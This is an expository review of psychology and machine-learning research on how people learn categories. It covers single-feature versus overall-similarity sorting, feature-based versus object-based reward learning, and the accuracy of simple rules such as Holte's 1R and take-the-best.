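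People may also rely on one feature because they haven't learned the others yet. Srinivasan reports that people who had learned the partly reliable features better were less likely to classify by a single feature. That would help explain how children become so accurate. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time is a good place to start, but a child who used only that feature would misclassify one animal in ten.

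## Do people take in single features first, or whole objects?

People who classified amoebas with many legs seemed to rely on one leg at a time. They may have taken in only one leg by the time they answered, or they may have seen the whole amoeba at once and then had to pick out a leg. Combination Theory and Differentiation Theory disagree about whether people take in single features or the whole object first, in the second or so between seeing an object and classifying it.

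Wills and colleagues gave the theories these names in 2015, but the ideas are older. In 1972, the psychologist Gregory Lockhead described an object at this early stage as a "holistic blob". Thomas Ward, another defender of Differentiation Theory, wrote in 1983 that "holistic, integral processing precedes analytic dimensional processing". On this view, people know almost immediately how alike two squares are overall, but need time and effort to work out that they match in size and differ in brightness. J. David Smith and Deborah Kemler Nelson drew the same conclusion from experiments in the 1980s.

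Combination Theory goes back at least to Ulric Neisser, who argued in 1967 that putting together a letter or figure takes time. Koen Lamberts developed a mathematical version in 1995. Like ALCOVE, Lamberts' model classifies an object by its similarity to remembered ones, but a feature has no influence until the person has taken it in. In a simple version, the probability that this has happened after t milliseconds is

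p_i(t) = 1 − exp(−q_i t),

where q_i is larger for more noticeable features. Suppose an object has four features, and a person has an even chance of taking in each one within 100 milliseconds. At that point the person has two of them on average, and all four only 6 percent of the time. After 400 milliseconds, the chance of having all four is 77 percent.

Fraser Milton and Andy Wills proposed a more deliberate process, which they call dimensional summation. A person checks the features in turn, counts how many point to each category and picks the category with the higher count. In both versions, using several features takes longer than using one, so people in a hurry should rely on single features more often, whereas Differentiation Theory predicts that they will do so less often.

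### Sorting boats

In the match-to-standards task, participants see two standards that differ in every feature, such as two boats with different flags, sails, portholes and hulls. They then see another boat and say which standard it goes with. This boat usually matches one standard in three features and the other in one. Participants get no feedback, because neither answer is wrong.

Researchers look at how someone sorts a set of ten boats, because a single answer gives little information. The set contains the two standards and eight boats with one odd feature each. Someone who sorts by overall similarity puts every boat with the standard it matches in at least three features. Someone who sorts by flag gives the same answers except for the two boats with odd flags. The researchers allow one mistake, so if someone sorts only one of those two boats by its flag, the answers fit both patterns.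 For this reason, the researchers also ask people how they sorted the boats.

In *Processes of Overall Similarity Sorting in Free Classification* (2008), Milton, Longmore and Wills used this task to test the effects of time pressure and mental load. The table shows how often people sorted in each way.

| Comparison | Overall similarity | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds for ten cards | 8% | 92% |
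| 15 minutes for ten cards | 58% | 42% |
| 1 second to see each boat | 18% | 61% |
| 4 seconds to see each boat | 58% | 29% |
| Remembering six digits while sorting | 17% | 72% |
| No digits to remember | 46% | 45% |

Each group had only 12 to 21 people, but all three comparisons were significant and favoured Combination Theory. Other studies from the same laboratory found that people who sort by overall similarity look at more features and have larger working memories. However, Ward, Smith and Kemler Nelson had found the opposite effect of time pressure with a different task.

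### A fault in the scoring

In that task, people see three objects, known as a triad, that vary in two features, and choose the two that go together best. A and B are identical in one feature and very different in the other, while B and C are close in both but identical in neither. Researchers took choosing A and B as a sign that people had separated the features, and choosing B and C as a sign that they had judged by overall similarity. Under time pressure, people chose B and C more often.

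But someone who uses a single feature will also choose B and C half the time. Suppose the objects are squares that vary in size and brightness. In some triads A and B are equally bright, and in others they are the same size.

| What the person looks for | A and B equally bright | A and B the same size |
|---|---|---|
| An identical feature | A and B | A and B |
| Overall similarity | B and C | B and C |
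| Similar brightness, ignoring size | A and B | B and C |
| Similar size, ignoring brightness | B and C | A and B |

People looking for an identical feature have to check both size and brightness to find it every time. If time pressure makes them check only one, their share of "B and C" answers will rise from zero to 50 percent, even though none of them is using overall similarity.

Wills and colleagues therefore compared each person's full set of answers with every strategy and chose the strategy that predicted the most answers. They applied this method to data from Milton and colleagues' triad experiment, and to new versions of the experiments by Smith and Kemler Nelson and by Ward. Each of the four experiments had between 79 and 150 participants. The table shows the share of people who used each strategy.

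| Objects | Viewing time | One feature | Overall similarity | Identical feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 1 second | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Boats | 7.5 seconds | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Grey squares | 1 second | 38% | 13% | 49% |
| Grey squares | 5 seconds | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Dotted lines | 2 seconds | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Dotted lines | 5 seconds | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Dotted lines, with limits on answering time | Under 2 seconds | 9% | 88% | 3% |
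| Dotted lines, with limits on answering time | Over 5 seconds | 21% | 56% | 22% |

With the new scoring, time pressure significantly increased the use of single features for boats and squares, which Differentiation Theory can't easily explain. All four experiments had seemed to support the theory under the old scoring, though the effect in the last was not significant.

Guessing might inflate these figures, because a person who answers at random can match either of two single-feature strategies by luck, while each of the other kinds has only one strategy to match. But guessing can't explain the whole pattern. In the experiment with boats, "A and C", which fits none of the strategies, made up 13 percent of answers at both two and three seconds, while the share of people using one feature fell from 76 to 44 percent.

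The results with dotted lines are harder for Combination Theory to explain. Time pressure made people use overall similarity more and single features less, though the decrease in single-feature use wasn't significant. Wills and colleagues explain this by assuming that combining two features equally takes less time than giving extra weight to whichever one is identical. This assumption is plausible, but they acknowledge that it makes the theory more flexible. People also seem more inclined to judge some objects by overall similarity, however long they look at them.

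### Doctors, policemen and counting backwards

The other classic studies concerned learning. In 1984, Kemler Nelson had people learn about cartoon faces of doctors and policemen, which varied in hair, ears, nose and moustache. One feature, say hair, always matched the profession, while each of the others matched it three times out of four. A test face might then have a doctor's hair with a policeman's ears, nose and moustache. Kemler Nelson took the answer "doctor" as a sign that people were relying on hair, and "policeman" as a sign that they were judging by overall similarity. But someone who looked only at noses would also answer "policeman".

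Kemler Nelson checked for this problem, but counted people as using a single feature only if that feature fitted their answers perfectly. Wills and colleagues calculated from the published figures that, among people who hadn't been told to learn the categories, the best single imperfect feature predicted 94 percent of answers on average. Overall similarity could have predicted at most 84 percent of their answers to the crucial faces.

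They then repeated the experiment twice, with 106 and 75 students. Some students tried to learn the professions. The others only judged whether they had seen each face before, while a uniform below it showed the profession. Another 82 students did a new version of a 1989 experiment by Smith and Shapiro, in which people learned two groups of nonsense words, such as "MUFA" and "VOSY", either with full attention or while counting backwards in sevens.

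| Materials | Training | Perfect feature | Another single feature | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Told to learn the professions | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| Faces | Not told | 34% | 65% | 1% |
| Faces, repeated | Told to learn the professions | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Faces, repeated | Not told | 30% | 57% | 14% |
| Nonsense words | Full attention | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | Counting backwards | 41% | 59% | 0% |

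Distracted learners still used one feature, but often not the best one. Smith and Shapiro described people under time pressure as grabbing "any attribute in a cognitive storm", and Wills and colleagues think the phrase also fits people under mental load.

These results remove an argument for Differentiation Theory but do not refute it, since finding the best of four features could take effort under either theory. Still, Differentiation Theory does not easily explain why so few distracted people used overall similarity, which it predicts would be the easiest strategy.

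### A reversal at a quarter of a second

A 2008 result that doesn't depend on the faulty scoring is still a problem for Combination Theory. Milton and colleagues had 56 students sort boats shown for 64, 256, 384 or 640 milliseconds. Sorting by overall similarity became more common between 64 and 256 milliseconds, though the increase was just short of statistical significance. It then became significantly less common at 384 milliseconds, and more common again at 640.

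Milton and colleagues had predicted this pattern by assuming that both theories are right, but at different moments. In their account, people take in features one by one, merge them into a whole, separate the whole into features again, and then, if they have time, count the features. A similar rise and fall in their triad experiment seemed to support this account until Wills and colleagues rescored the data.

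The evidence for the drop between 256 and 384 milliseconds therefore comes from two groups of 14 people. In *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli*, Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2025) write that they have found only this one result favouring Differentiation Theory in twenty years of looking, and they suggest revisiting it.

### Colours seen for a tenth of a second

People find integral features, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, hard to separate, so these features should suit Differentiation Theory best. Edmunds and colleagues tested the opposite idea, that people take in brightness and saturation separately at first but combine them very quickly. They showed 46 students groups of three red squares for 100 or 2,000 milliseconds.

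Overall similarity best described nearly everyone's responses in both groups, so viewing time at first seemed to make no difference. Edmunds and colleagues then analysed each block of eight triads separately. Single features best described 12 percent of blocks at the short viewing time and 2 percent at the long one. Because they had chosen this analysis after seeing the data, they repeated the experiment with 50 more students and found 14 and 1 percent. They also had 24 people rate how similar the colours looked, and used the ratings to correct the assumed distances between colours. With this correction, the figures for both experiments combined rose to 32 and 9 percent.

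The direction of the effect supports Combination Theory, but even at 100 milliseconds, overall similarity described two-thirds of the blocks. Mistakes could also account for part of the effect. Overall similarity and a single feature lead to different answers for only four of the eight triads in a block, so three mistakes can make a block look like single-feature use. People probably make more mistakes when they see the colours so briefly. Edmunds and colleagues hope another laboratory will repeat the work, perhaps with tones that vary in pitch and loudness.

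### One after another, side by side or pooled

A different approach is to measure how long people take to apply a rule they already know. In *Logical-Rule Models of Classification Response Times* (2010), Fific, Little and Nosofsky used objects made of two rectangles. The left rectangle was red and varied in saturation, and the right one contained a vertical line that varied in position. An object belonged to category A if its red wasn't the most saturated and its line wasn't the furthest to the left.

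Each feature of a category A object could be easy to judge, because it was far from the boundary, or hard, because it was close. This gives four kinds of object. If T is the average response time, and the letters E and H stand for easy and hard, the test is

contrast = (T_HH − T_HE) − (T_EH − T_EE).

Suppose an easy judgment takes 200 milliseconds and a hard one 300. If people judge the features one after another, each hard feature adds 100 milliseconds to the total. If they judge them at the same time, they wait only for the slowest judgment, so a second hard feature adds no time.

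If people pool the features, they add the evidence from both to a single running total. Suppose the total goes up by one each millisecond if both features look right and down by one otherwise, and the person answers when it reaches 100. If an easy feature looks right 95 percent of the time and a hard one 80 percent, the last row shows the approximate average times.

| How people process the features | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Contrast |
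|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 400 | 500 | 600 | 0 |
| Side by side | 200 | 300 | 300 | −100 |
| Pooled | 124 | 192 | 357 | +97 |

Little, Nosofsky and colleagues (2012) report in *Logical Rules and the Classification of Integral-Dimension Stimuli* that, in earlier studies, people judged separable features one after another when the features were in different places, but sometimes judged them at the same time when they overlapped. They then tested colours that varied in brightness and saturation, and the model that pooled the two features fitted best.

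The evidence for separable features is weaker than it sounds, because Fific and colleagues began by telling five people to check one feature first and the other only if necessary. They did this to give their models a fair first test. In a later experiment, they gave some people more freedom.

Little and colleagues see the pooling of brightness and saturation as further evidence that people process integral features holistically. That doesn't necessarily support Differentiation Theory, because in the pooled model each feature supplies its own evidence before the two are combined, as Combination Theory proposes. But Fific and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this model is mathematically identical to one that samples the object as a whole. Response times can therefore show that people pool brightness and saturation, but not whether the two were ever separate.

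Researchers have also applied these models to faces, which many psychologists consider the clearest example of holistic perception. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* used morphed faces and reported differences between individuals. The title of *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (2025) states a conclusion that fits Combination Theory better. Edmunds and colleagues cite other evidence that holistic processing of faces emerges only after about 400 milliseconds.

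### From one decision to a search for rules

If using overall similarity means counting features, people should do it better once they know what each feature indicates. Wills, Ellett and colleagues tested this in *A dimensional summation account of polymorphous category learning* (2020). They used family resemblance categories in which each object had five features and belonged to whichever category had more of them. Some students first learned what each feature indicated by itself, while others spent the same number of trials on complete objects. When both groups then classified complete objects, the students who had started with single features were about 18 percentage points more accurate and took 1.8 seconds longer to answer. In a later experiment, the advantage disappeared when students had to do a separate counting task at the same time.

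This is hard to reconcile with the popular theory that people have a separate system that learns overall similarity without effort. Wills, Ellett and colleagues argue that much of the evidence for such a system is flawed, but much of the case against it comes from their own group. They also need to explain why people recognise everyday objects such as dogs so quickly, apparently without counting their features. In 2015, Wills and colleagues suggested that long practice may replace counting with direct recall of similar objects.

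None of these experiments establishes the order in which people try rules. Most participants in learning experiments have several seconds to look at each object, so they can take in all its features before answering, whatever they noticed first. They may still try one-feature rules first because using a second feature takes extra effort, but the experiments with faces and nonsense words don't show that they did so. Someone whose attention had gradually settled on the wrong feature would give the same answers as someone who had tested that feature and accepted it too soon.

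Taking in features first may not help a learner much with colours. Even if people perceive brightness and saturation separately for the first tenth of a second, they soon combine the two and then struggle to separate them. By the time a learner hears whether an answer was right, the feature that the rule depends on may be hard to pick out again.

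## Learning the value of features before the value of whole objects

A learner who hears that an answer was wrong can drop the hypothesis behind it. Rewards are often less clear, because a good choice can go unrewarded and a poor one can be rewarded by luck. People then have to estimate how often each option is rewarded. They can make these estimates for whole objects or for feature values. Using feature values requires far fewer estimates when objects have many features.

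### What one reward teaches

Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision*, simulated both kinds of learner. If V is the estimated chance of a reward and α is the learning rate, V rises by α(1 − V) after a reward and falls by αV after no reward. The object-based learner changes only its estimate for the object it chose. The feature-based learner changes its estimates for all of that object's features. To judge an object, it combines the estimate for its colour, p, with the estimate for its shape, q, using Bayes' rule:

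estimate for the object = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and a red square brings a reward. The feature-based learner raises its estimates for "red" and "square" to 0.55 each.

| Object | Object-based estimate | Feature-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Red triangle | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0.55 |
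| Blue triangle | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The feature-based learner now expects more from red triangles and blue squares, although it has tried neither. If objects had four features with four values each, a single outcome would change its estimates for 175 of the 256 possible objects.

### The crossover point

In some of their experiments, Farashahi and colleagues used four coloured shapes that gave rewards 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent of the time, in various arrangements. The table shows one arrangement where features predict rewards well and one where they mislead, along with the estimates that a feature-based learner would reach with enough practice.

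| Object | Features predict well: true chance | Estimate from features | Features mislead: true chance | Estimate from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 90% | 86% | 90% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 70% | 73% | 30% | 60% |
| Blue square | 30% | 27% | 10% | 40% |
| Blue triangle | 10% | 14% | 70% | 40% |

In the misleading arrangement, red objects yield a reward more often on average, so the feature-based learner prefers the red triangle to the blue one, even though the blue triangle yields a reward more than twice as often. If every pair of objects is equally common, someone who always picks the better object gets a reward 73 percent of the time in either arrangement. A perfect feature-based learner also gets a reward 73 percent of the time when features predict well, but only 57 percent of the time when they mislead.

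Even when features predict well, the estimates based on them are slightly off, so an object-based learner will eventually do better. Farashahi and colleagues call this moment the crossover point. To find it, they took the difference between the estimates for each pair of objects, counted it as negative if the worse object had the higher estimate, and averaged over all pairs. The next table gives this average in percentage points for a learner that has a learning rate of 0.1 and tries all four objects equally often, leaving out chance variation.

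| Trials | Object-based, either arrangement | Feature-based, features predict well | Feature-based, features mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| 48 | 33 | 40 | 6 |
| 100 | 43 | 43 | 7 |
| 200 | 46 | 43 | 7 |

When features predict well, the feature-based learner initially learns about twice as fast, because each colour and shape appears on half of the trials, while each object appears on only a quarter. The object-based learner overtakes it after about 100 trials. When features mislead, the object-based learner is ahead from the start.

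In the simulations by Farashahi and colleagues, the object-based learner took longer to overtake the feature-based learner when features predicted rewards better, when the learning rate was lower, and when there were more possible objects. If the rewards change before it gets ahead, the object-based learner has to start learning again.

### Four experiments

Farashahi and colleagues tested these ideas on students at Dartmouth College. In the first two experiments, the arrangement of rewards changed without warning every 48 trials. There were four objects and four feature values, so feature-based learning didn't reduce the number of estimates. In the other two experiments, the arrangement stayed the same. One feature predicted rewards imperfectly, and the other predicted little or nothing by itself.

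The last two columns of the table show how many people's choices fitted each kind of learning better.

| Experiment | Rewards | How well features predicted them | Objects / feature values | People analysed | Feature-based | Object-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing | Well | 4 / 4 | 43 of 51 | 38 | 5 |
| 2 | Changing | Misleading | 4 / 4 | 21 of 41 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | Fixed | Partly | 9 / 6 | 27 of 36 | 8 | 19 |
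| 4 | Fixed | Partly, but better than in 3 | 16 / 8 | 25 of 36 | 19 | 6 |

People therefore tended to rely on features when features predicted rewards well, and on objects when features were misleading. This is sensible, but it isn't obvious how they knew which to rely on, since nobody told them how the rewards worked.

Farashahi and colleagues excluded people who didn't win clearly more often than chance, and one person who gave the same response throughout. These exclusions removed almost half of the participants in the second experiment. The cut-off was a win rate of about 54 percent, and even a perfect feature-based learner could reach only about 57 percent, so the rule may have removed people who kept relying on features. When the researchers analysed the excluded participants separately, they found that the group favoured neither the feature-based nor the object-based approach. They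 suspected that most of the group had stopped trying because the task was so hard.

The third and fourth experiments tracked the shift from learning about features to learning about objects more directly. To shorten the sessions, the researchers showed only eight of the nine possible objects in one experiment and 12 of the 16 in the other. They periodically asked people how often each object led to a reward, and modelled the answers as a weighted mixture of the object's true chance of reward and the chance estimated from its features. With nine possible objects, the relative weight on the true chance rose from 0.32 in the first two rounds of questions to 0.62 in the last two. With 16, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.24.

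The larger number of objects may not be the only reason for this difference. Features also predicted rewards better in the fourth experiment, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.57 in the third, which gave people less reason to stop using them. People also had less practice with each object in the fourth experiment. Because they saw the outcomes for both objects on every trial, they saw about 70 outcomes per object in each session of the third experiment and 56 in the fourth.

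People may have been learning about objects from the start. Farashahi and colleagues built a network model in which some units learn about features and others about objects, both from the first trial. The group with the larger difference between its estimates for the two options determines the choice. Feature estimates usually diverge sooner, so they determine most early choices. The model reproduced the pattern in all four experiments.

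### All features at once

Feature-based learners in these models learn about all of an object's features at once, instead of testing one at a time as people do in theories of limited capacity. They may still rely on one feature more than the others. Farashahi and colleagues found that people's choices depended more on the more informative feature, but that people didn't completely ignore the other one.

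The researchers also looked for direct signs of feature-based learning in people's choices. Suppose someone has just chosen a red square and must then choose between an object that shares one feature value with it and an object that shares neither. A feature-based learner should pick the object that shares a value more often if choosing the red square was rewarded than if it wasn't. People whose choices fitted feature-based learning showed this pattern in all four experiments.

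This is limited evidence for learning in parallel, because someone who tested "red" for a while and then "square" could show the same pattern on average. Farashahi and colleagues didn't compare their models with a model of rule testing. Their experiments show that people generalise from one object to others that share a feature value, but not that each person learned about both features on every trial.

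### Faster learning or fewer estimates?

Farashahi and colleagues argue that people use features mainly because doing so lets them adapt quickly without making their estimates noisier. An object-based learner can adapt faster by raising its learning rate, but then each lucky or unlucky outcome changes its estimates more. A feature-based learner can keep a low rate because it updates several estimates after each outcome. On this view, having fewer estimates to learn is a secondary benefit.

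If objects have m features with n values each and are all equally common, each object appears on one trial in n^m and each feature value on one trial in n. A feature-based learner therefore gets n^(m−1) times as much practice with each estimate as a learner that values whole objects. This number is the product of the two benefits, since the feature-based learner has fewer estimates by a factor of n^(m−1)/m and updates m of them after each outcome.

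| Features and values | Reduction in estimates | Updates per outcome | Extra practice per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, 2 values each | none | 2 | 2 times |
| 2 features, 3 values each | 1.5 times | 2 | 3 times |
| 2 features, 4 values each | 2 times | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 features, 3 values each | 3 times | 3 | 9 times |
| 4 features, 4 values each | 16 times | 4 | 64 times |

The first experiment used objects like those in the top row. Feature-based learning didn't reduce the number of estimates for these objects, but it still fitted nearly everyone's choices, so having fewer estimates can't be the only reason people use features. For objects with many features, though, having fewer estimates accounts for most of the extra practice.

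It is less clear that people in the first experiment used the extra updates. When both options shared a feature value, such as red, the best-fitting feature-based models updated only the feature that differed. A model that always updated both features of the chosen object fitted worse than all the others. If all pairs were equally common, two-thirds of them shared a value, so people often seem to have learned about only one of the chosen object's two features.

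Feature-based learning also does not avoid extra noise entirely. With two features of two values each, an object-based learner with a learning rate of 0.2 initially learns about as fast as a feature-based learner with a rate of 0.1. A rough calculation for rewards near 50 percent shows that the two are also about equally noisy when they compare objects that differ in both features, because the feature-based learner combines two uncertain estimates for each object. The feature-based learner is more precise only when the objects share a feature value.

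The experiments also don't show that people rely on features because rewards change. Showing that would require a version of the first experiment in which the rewards stayed the same. People might well have relied on features there too, since features predicted the rewards so well.

### From one feature to a combination

When objects have three features, people can also learn about combinations of two features. Farashahi and Soltani (2021), in *Computational mechanisms of distributed value representations and mixed learning strategies*, studied this with 27 objects that varied in colour, pattern and shape. They recruited 92 students and excluded 25 who did no better than chance. The remaining 67 each made 432 choices and estimated the objects' chances of reward five times during the task.

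For some people, shape was informative by itself, with the three shapes leading to a reward 30, 50 and 70 percent of the time on average. Every colour and every pattern led to a reward about half the time, but combinations of the two did so between 27 and 74 percent of the time. Colour and pattern were therefore useful only together, much as in a Type II problem.

A model that learned about the informative feature and about combinations of the other two features fitted best for 41 people. Feature-based learning fitted best for 21, and object-based learning for only five. The informative feature influenced people's own estimates before the informative combination did. The feature's influence typically took 69 trials to cover about 63 percent of the distance to its final level, while the combination's took 985. The second figure is more than twice the length of the session, so it is an extrapolation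 and may be far off.

If the speed of learning depended only on practice, combinations would take about three times as long to learn as the feature, because each shape appears in a third of the objects and each combination of colour and pattern in a ninth. By these figures, people took 14 times as long. Neural networks that Farashahi and Soltani trained for comparison came closer to the expected ratio, taking 80 trials for the feature and 201 for the combination. People may have started to consider combinations only after finding that colour and pattern were no use alone, or they may have found nine combinations hard to remember.

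Extra practice doesn't guarantee that features come first either. In simulations, a learner that used combinations and had a high learning rate could be more accurate over the first 50 trials than a feature-based learner with a low rate. The order also depended on the networks' connections. When Farashahi and Soltani cut those from certain inhibitory units to excitatory ones, the networks relied mainly on whole objects.

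### When only one feature matters

In experiments published in 2015, Yael Niv and colleagues used a task closer to a search for a one-feature rule. People chose between three objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. They knew that only one feature mattered, and that choosing the object with one value of that feature, such as red, would earn a reward 75 percent of the time, while choosing either of the others would earn one 25 percent of the time. After about 30 trials, a new game began with a different rule.

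A model that kept nine estimates, one for each feature value, described people's learning better than a Bayesian model that tracked all nine possible rules or a model that learned a separate value for each whole object. After each choice, it updated the estimates for the chosen object's three features and let the other six fade towards zero. If someone keeps choosing red objects of different shapes, the estimate for "red" grows, while the estimates for "square" and "circle" fade whenever the person chooses another shape. The learner therefore comes to rely on colour without having tested a rule about it.

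Geana (2014), working with Niv, tested the two explanations by trying to make people's learning easier or harder. During the task, a model estimated what each participant had learned so far, and the researchers used these estimates to choose objects. This worked when the estimates came from a reinforcement-learning model, which adjusts values after each reward, but not when they came from a Bayesian model. This result is stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than a better fit to past choices, because the model had to predict what would change people's learning.

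Some newer models separate how much a feature matters from how much reward each version of it brings. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* (2024) describes such a model for objects made of lines and shapes. The model multiplies the estimated value of each line or shape by the attention given to that feature, and more attention to lines means less to shapes. Someone who has learned that lines matter can therefore attend to new lines before knowing which ones are rewarded. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) applies attention models to rats to test whether attention affects their choices, their learning or both. It measures attention partly from the rats' head movements.

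### Mixing estimates with hypotheses

In *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, Song, Baah and colleagues (2022) compared these models with a search through rules. On each trial of their online experiment, 102 people built an object by choosing its colour, shape and texture, or leaving any of these to the computer. One, two or three features mattered, and each of those had one rewarding value. An object earned a reward 20 percent of the time if it had none of the rewarding values and 80 percent of the time if it had all of them. Each person played 18 games of 30 trials, and was told how many features mattered before half of the games.

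There were nine possible one-feature rules, 27 two-feature rules and 27 three-feature rules. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to people's actual choices. Random choice among the 64 possible responses would give a probability of 1.6 percent.

| Model | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Weighs every possible rule with Bayes' rule | 4.5% |
| Updates feature estimates and lets unused ones fade | 11.8% |
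| Tests one rule at a time and picks the next at random | 16.0% |
| Tests one rule at a time and uses feature estimates to pick the next | 20.2% |

The best model combines the two ways of learning. Suppose someone has been testing "red squares" and gives up after several failures. If objects with dots have often led to reward in the meantime, the next rule will probably include dots. The model learns about every feature of each object, even those outside the rule it is testing. The hybrid that Vong and colleagues fitted to people classifying amoebas was more limited, because it learned about only one leg at a time.

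People also changed the mixture to suit the task. Song and colleagues measured each part's contribution by how much worse the model did without it. When people knew that more features mattered, rule testing contributed less and feature estimates more. When they didn't know, the balance changed much less from game to game. Rule testing is quick when there are nine rules to try, but slow when there are 27 and a good rule can fail by chance.

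The task may have encouraged people to test rules, because they could build any object they wanted to try. In the experiments by Farashahi and colleagues, people could choose only between the two objects on the screen. The amount of control people have may therefore affect whether they value all features in parallel or test one rule at a time.

Song and colleagues' results also provide some evidence against a few-feature bias. When people didn't know how many features mattered, complex rules had a higher starting weight than simple ones in the best model. In games where only one feature mattered, people were more likely to say afterwards that an irrelevant feature had mattered if they hadn't known the number in advance.

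But this doesn't show that people generally expect complex rules. Everyone knew from the instructions that two or three features might matter. People could also choose extra features without penalty, and doing so was a good strategy because it stopped the computer from varying those features at random. Such choices could wrongly count in the model as evidence that people believed in complex rules. For the games where people lacked this information, the model used an average of the starting weights from the other games instead of estimating them separately.

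The rules in this task were also unusually easy to build up one feature at a time, because each correct value raised the chance of a reward by itself. People couldn't have worked this way in a Type VI problem, where no feature helps until the learner considers all three.

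## Does starting with simple rules pay off?

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a bias that helps with every possible problem, so whether starting simple helps depends on the problems learners meet. Researchers have tested simple rules on real data about subjects ranging from mushrooms to house prices. They have also studied what happens to learners whose first rule is mostly right.

### One feature against a decision tree

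*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) compared one-feature rules with decision trees. In a decision tree, the value of one feature determines which feature to check next. Holte's program, 1R, uses a single feature and assigns each of its values to the category most common among the training examples with that value. The trees came from C4, one of the best learning programs of the time.

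Holte trained each program on two-thirds of a dataset, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. The table shows seven of the 16 datasets. For comparison, its second column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common category.

| Dataset | Most common category | One feature | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
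| Irises | 33.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |
| Average of all 16 | 60.0% | 80.2% | 85.9% |

On average, using a single feature gave more than three-quarters of a whole tree's improvement over always choosing the most common category. Even whole trees checked an average of only 2.3 features to classify an object.

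The chess and soybean datasets account for much of the remaining gap. Without them, one-feature rules were 3.1 percentage points less accurate than trees, instead of 5.7. Most features in these two datasets have few values, which limits what a one-feature rule can do. For example, a feature with two values can't separate four soybean diseases. A chess expert had also designed the chess features specifically for a program that learns trees.

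Holte judged that at least nine of the datasets were typical of problems that arise in practice. But they don't include the hardest problems, such as using a basic description of a chess board to determine whether the position is won.

The small gap is less impressive in some datasets than in others. In the breast cancer data, one-feature rules came close to trees only because neither did much better than always choosing the most common category. In the thyroid data, the gap was less than two points, but the one-feature rules made three times as many mistakes as the trees. *In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argues that the difference in accuracy, though small, is significant.

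Part of the gap came from choosing the wrong feature. If 1R had always chosen the one-feature rule that turned out to do best on the new examples, it would have been within 2.1 points of the trees on average. No learner could do this in practice, because it doesn't have the answers to the new examples when it chooses a rule.

Holte recommended a "simplicity first" way to design learning programs. The program searches a small set of simple rules, and its designer adds slightly more complicated ones only to correct a specific failing. If none of the simple rules is good enough, the designer knows more complexity is needed. Someone who starts with complicated rules and gets poor results can't tell whether a simpler rule would have done better. Holte cites a program that learned a tree with 12 end points from the congressional votes. Its accuracy was 88.2 percent, seven percentage points lower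 than that of a rule based on a single vote.

The approach is weakest when features matter only in combination, as in a Type II problem. Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995) say in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier* that most practical learning programs often dismiss such features as irrelevant. They extended 1R to avoid this.

### Deciding on the first difference

Take-the-best, which decides between two options by the first feature that separates them, has also done well on real data. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the rule with homelessness in American cities. The table lists six features of four cities, starting with the most reliable feature.

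| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | yes | no | yes | no |
| Few vacant homes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Warm climate | yes | no | yes | yes |
| High unemployment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| High poverty | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Little public housing | yes | yes | no | no |

Someone using take-the-best would correctly guess from rent control alone that Los Angeles has a higher rate of homelessness than Chicago. They would have to check all six features to separate Los Angeles from New York. They would wrongly put New York above Chicago, because New York has rent control and Chicago doesn't. Over the six pairs of cities, they would be right five times and check an average of two features per pair. Someone who counted the features in favour of each city would give the same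 six answers, but would check every feature each time.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries and school drop-out rates. They compared it with counting features and with multiple regression, which gives each feature the weight that best fits the known cases. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*.

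| Method | Features checked | Accuracy on known cases | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting features for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| First difference, features in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones, compared with four for take-the-best. With few examples, some of the regression weights reflect coincidences. Take-the-best only has to rank the features by reliability, and a feature that was very reliable in one half of the cities is usually reliable in the other half too.

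The last row shows that using few features isn't enough. Checking them in random order was the least accurate method on new cases, so take-the-best's success depends on which features it checks first. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that a more elaborate Bayesian method, which accounted for how the features depend on one another, was up to three points more accurate than take-the-best.

Some problems suit take-the-best well. Suppose the ideal weights for three features are 4, 2 and 1. The second and third features together can never outweigh the first, so a person who stops at the first difference gives the same answers as one who adds up all the weights. In four of the 20 problems, each weight was similarly larger than all the later ones combined. *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics* examined 51 natural environments and found that this pattern was common,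 as were two others that help simple rules. When many features have similar value, counting them works better.

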